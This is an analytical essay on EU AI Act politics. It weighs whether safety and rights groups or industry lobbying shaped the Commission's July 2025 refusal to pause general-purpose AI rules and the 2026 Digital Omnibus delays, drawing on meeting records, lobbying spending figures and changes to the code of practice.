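The defenders probably had little effect on the Commission's July 2025 refusal to pause the rules. By then the Commission had almost no time to change the law, and the most direct public arguments against a delay appeared only after it had refused. The defenders may have had more effect on the Digital Omnibus of 2026, but mainly on provisions other than the dates for general-purpose AI models.

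### What would show influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect a campaign to a decision: meetings with officials, arguments or wording that officials adopt, officials' own accounts of their reasons, and a change of position after someone intervened. Meetings are the weakest evidence because officials often listen to people and then ignore them. A change that matches a specific request is much stronger evidence, especially if few others asked for it.

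The best example of apparent influence in this dispute concerns the code of practice, and it favoured industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a spring 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. In identical wording, both companies asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. The drafters may have had their own legal reasons, but the request was specific and the change followed it. Much less is known about whether the defenders of the schedule influenced the August date.

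### The refusal of July 2025

The rights groups' letter and Caroli and Uuk's article both appeared after the Commission ruled out a pause on 4 July, so neither can have caused the refusal. The experts' letter of 25 June came early enough, but it was about the code. Zenner and Hallensleben opposed a pause while the Commission was reportedly still considering one, so their article is more likely to have influenced the decision, though its timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

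The defenders could also have made their case in private. Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, met the Future of Life Institute on 21 February 2025 about the Act's implementation and the think tank Pour Demain on 6 March about the code, according to *Michael McNamara* (2026), a copy of his declared meetings. Both meetings were before the campaign for a pause began in May. In May and June he met Amazon, Atlassian, Logitech, Meta and OpenAI about the Act, AI policy or simplification.

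At the end of June, the Future of Life Institute stated in the German lobby register that it wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders (Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025)). The safety organisations seem to have used much of their access to argue about what the code should contain.

The schedule's defenders may also have been opposing a delay that the Commission was not considering. MLex understood in June that the Commission was discussing a delay only for the high-risk rules, not for the duties on general-purpose AI models.

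The shortage of time best explains the July outcome, because the last realistic moment to propose a law had passed in mid-June. But on 2 July the law firm Addleshaw Goddard was still asking in *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) whether the August date would move.

The Commission could also have promised to lift the duties after they had begun to apply, so the calendar does not fully explain its refusal. It seems to have left open a narrower or later grace period, since Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that it was ruling out a "generalised" one "at this stage".

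The code made such a promise less necessary. Its final text was almost ready to publish, so the Commission knew the main complaint, that guidance was missing, would soon be out of date. The coming year without fines also made it easier to refuse.

Another possible reason is that the Commission did not want to appear to give in to Washington by agreeing to a pause in July. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported at the end of April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in implementing the Act.

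But four months later, while the American pressure continued, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, so fear of appearing weak can't have been decisive in general. It might have mattered more for the model duties, since most of the largest developers are American. Members of the Parliament pressed Virkkunen in the summer of 2025 to answer Donald Trump's tariff threats firmly, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). But Trump made the remarks that angered some of them only after the Commission had refused to pause the rules.

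The Commission also had an interest in protecting its role as the only supervisor of model developers. Regnier cited only the deadlines in the law, but a spokesperson would be unlikely to admit publicly that the Commission wanted to keep its powers.

### The Omnibus of 2026

The lack of time mattered less after the summer, and the defenders had longer to make their case. On 22 September 2025 Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), which left room for a partial delay. On 10 November Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft did not postpone the AI rules, but nine days later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk ones. The Commission may have changed its mind late, or the draft may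 have been only the bill on data, since the Commission split its package into two bills.

The priorities of industrial companies explain this outcome better than they explain the events of July, when the Champions asked for a delay to both sets of rules. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, asked in the autumn consultation for a delay to the high-risk rules only. Answering criticism of its lobbying, DigitalEurope (2026) said its work on the Omnibus focused on industries such as machinery, health technology, energy and cybersecurity. With 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, each with one vote, it had little reason to fight for a pause that would mainly help a few model developers. CCIA Europe and Meta still wanted the wider pause.

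McNamara became one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the bill. Between 3 February and 16 April 2026 he declared 20 meetings about it, mostly with companies and trade associations, including OpenAI, IBM and Mastercard. He also met the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a rights group. None of the organisations he named works mainly on AI safety, although one declaration gives no name.

This is only one member's list, and advocates can reach a negotiator through assistants or colleagues. Still, judging by this list, safety organisations do not seem to have fought hard to save the model rules. They may have thought they didn't need to, since neither the Parliament nor the Council proposed to change the dates for those rules.

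The evidence that the defenders had influence is stronger for the duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, had asked for the duty to be removed. When the Commission proposed removing it, Daniel Leufer of the rights group Access Now called this "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act", and Caroli objected too. Lawmakers then kept the duty.

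After the critics spoke, the text changed in the direction they wanted. But some of the lawmakers had negotiated the original Act and may not have needed persuading.

### Money and access

The digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions, according to an October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) lists their earlier estimates as €97 million for 2021 and €113 million for 2023.

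The two groups added up the lobbying spending that companies and associations declare in the EU's Transparency Register. Registrants declare a range, so the researchers counted the lowest figure in each, according to the translated news report *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. A company that declared between €100,000 and €200,000 would count as spending €100,000. For the smallest range, zero to €10,000, they instead used €5,000.

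This method should produce a low estimate if the declarations are accurate, but some are not. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), which covers companies and associations in all industries, at least 12 of the 175 declarations of €1 million or more seemed implausibly high.

The increase in spending since 2023 is also small when averaged per organisation. The number of digital companies and associations on the register rose from 565 to 733, according to a Computerworld article reprinted by Mincom, Cuba's communications ministry, so average spending rose only from €200,000 to about €206,000. Some of the newcomers were AI companies opening Brussels offices, and others may have registered because the EU tightened its rules on who must do so in December 2024. The ten largest spenders, however, increased their budgets from €40 million to €49 million, with Meta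 spending the most at €10 million.

The €151 million covers everything from telecoms to consumer law, so only part of it went to the campaign against the AI Act. The meeting counts are a slightly better measure of that campaign. In the first half of 2025, the largest technology companies had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials, 58 of them about AI, and 232 meetings with members of the Parliament. The industry as a whole employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Companies argue that these contacts help lawmakers understand complicated markets.

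Comparable figures for the safety organisations are scarce, because the EU has not required non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. Two organisations give some idea of the scale:

- The Future of Life Institute put its EU advocacy spending for 2024 at €446,619, including salaries and a consultancy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). It had six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time staff.
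- The Future Society had four people working part-time on EU policy in 2023, equal to two full-time staff. Its budget for all its work was just under €2 million, of which €365,000 came from the Future of Life Institute (LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024)).

Meta alone therefore spent about 22 times as much in Brussels as the Future of Life Institute, though on many more subjects. The Institute received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all from one foundation, according to Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). It uses that money for work around the world and has apparently chosen to spend little of it on lobbying in Brussels. The schedule's other supporters, such as the consumer organisation BEUC, had their own staff, so the defenders' total was larger than these two entries show.

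The August date was already law, so it would stand unless the companies could get the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to change it. This gave the defenders an advantage that money could not easily overcome, and the fact that the date held does not by itself show that they were remarkably effective.

The safety organisations may have done more to affect the outcome while lawmakers were still writing the Act, since without its duties there would have been nothing to postpone. The Future of Life Institute influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and won arguments against Google and Microsoft, according to a Politico report summarised by NEWS.am. This is evidence about the Act's contents and does not show that the Institute chose the date.

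### Who won

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (January 2026) compared the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying papers and concluded that the campaign by technology companies and the Trump administration to delay the Act had "clearly paid off". According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight changes the two groups examined matched what large technology companies wanted. Only three of the eight concerned the AI Act, and the rest were about data protection and privacy.

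DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the harmonised standards appeared. If the standards arrive in late 2026 as planned, the new December 2027 date for stand-alone systems will give it almost exactly the delay it requested.

Companies got the delay they wanted, but that does not prove their lobbying caused it. Governments also wanted more time, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the late standards as a key factor.

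The critics can also point to the code, which *Regulating AI Agents* finds was significantly shaped by industry. The third draft weakened several promises on copyright. For instance, a developer that obtained a dataset from someone else would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information, instead of carrying out "copyright due diligence" on the dataset.

The rules for the most capable models survived in the law itself, despite repeated attempts by Meta, the largest spender, to postpone them. The result is more mixed in practice, because the code sets out for developers what the Commission will accept.

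The code's safety chapter still covers the risks that most worried the safety organisations, such as weapons and loss of control. This may be partly because companies cared more about copyright. A person at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

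It is harder to say whether CCIA Europe got what it wanted. In the autumn consultation, it asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance was available. For general-purpose AI models, 12 months after the code would have been July 2026, and the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026 anyway. The original Act, not the campaign, therefore gave developers of new models about as long without fines as CCIA Europe wanted.

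The industrial companies gained most from the dispute, and Meta gained least relative to its demands. The safety organisations secured the duties on AI models that they cared about. The rights groups lost more, since they had opposed any delay and the EU postponed the rules they cared most about.

### How sure one can be

The table rates how likely it is that each factor made a real difference to the dates for general-purpose AI models and lists documents that could change the ratings.

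| Factor | July 2025 | Omnibus | Documents that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to change the law | Very likely | Possible, since a dispute could have held up the bill | The Commission's planning notes from May and June 2025 |
| The code was nearly ready, then finished | Likely | Very likely | Messages between the AI Office and Virkkunen's staff |
| The Commission's wish to keep its supervisory role | Possible | Likely | Comments by Commission departments on drafts of the Omnibus |
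| Reluctance to yield to Washington | Possible | Possible | The US mission's letter of April 2025 and any reply |
| Industrial companies' focus on the high-risk rules | Unlikely | Likely | Notes of governments' meetings with companies |
| The defenders' advocacy | Unlikely | Possible | Notes of officials' meetings with safety and rights groups |

Some of these documents may become public, because EU law gives people the right to request them. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory has used that right to ask for the names of people invited to five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held in September 2025 to prepare the Omnibus (Vranken). Those names would show only who had access, but internal drafts and comments could show whether anyone in the Commission proposed postponing the model duties and, if so, who argued against it.
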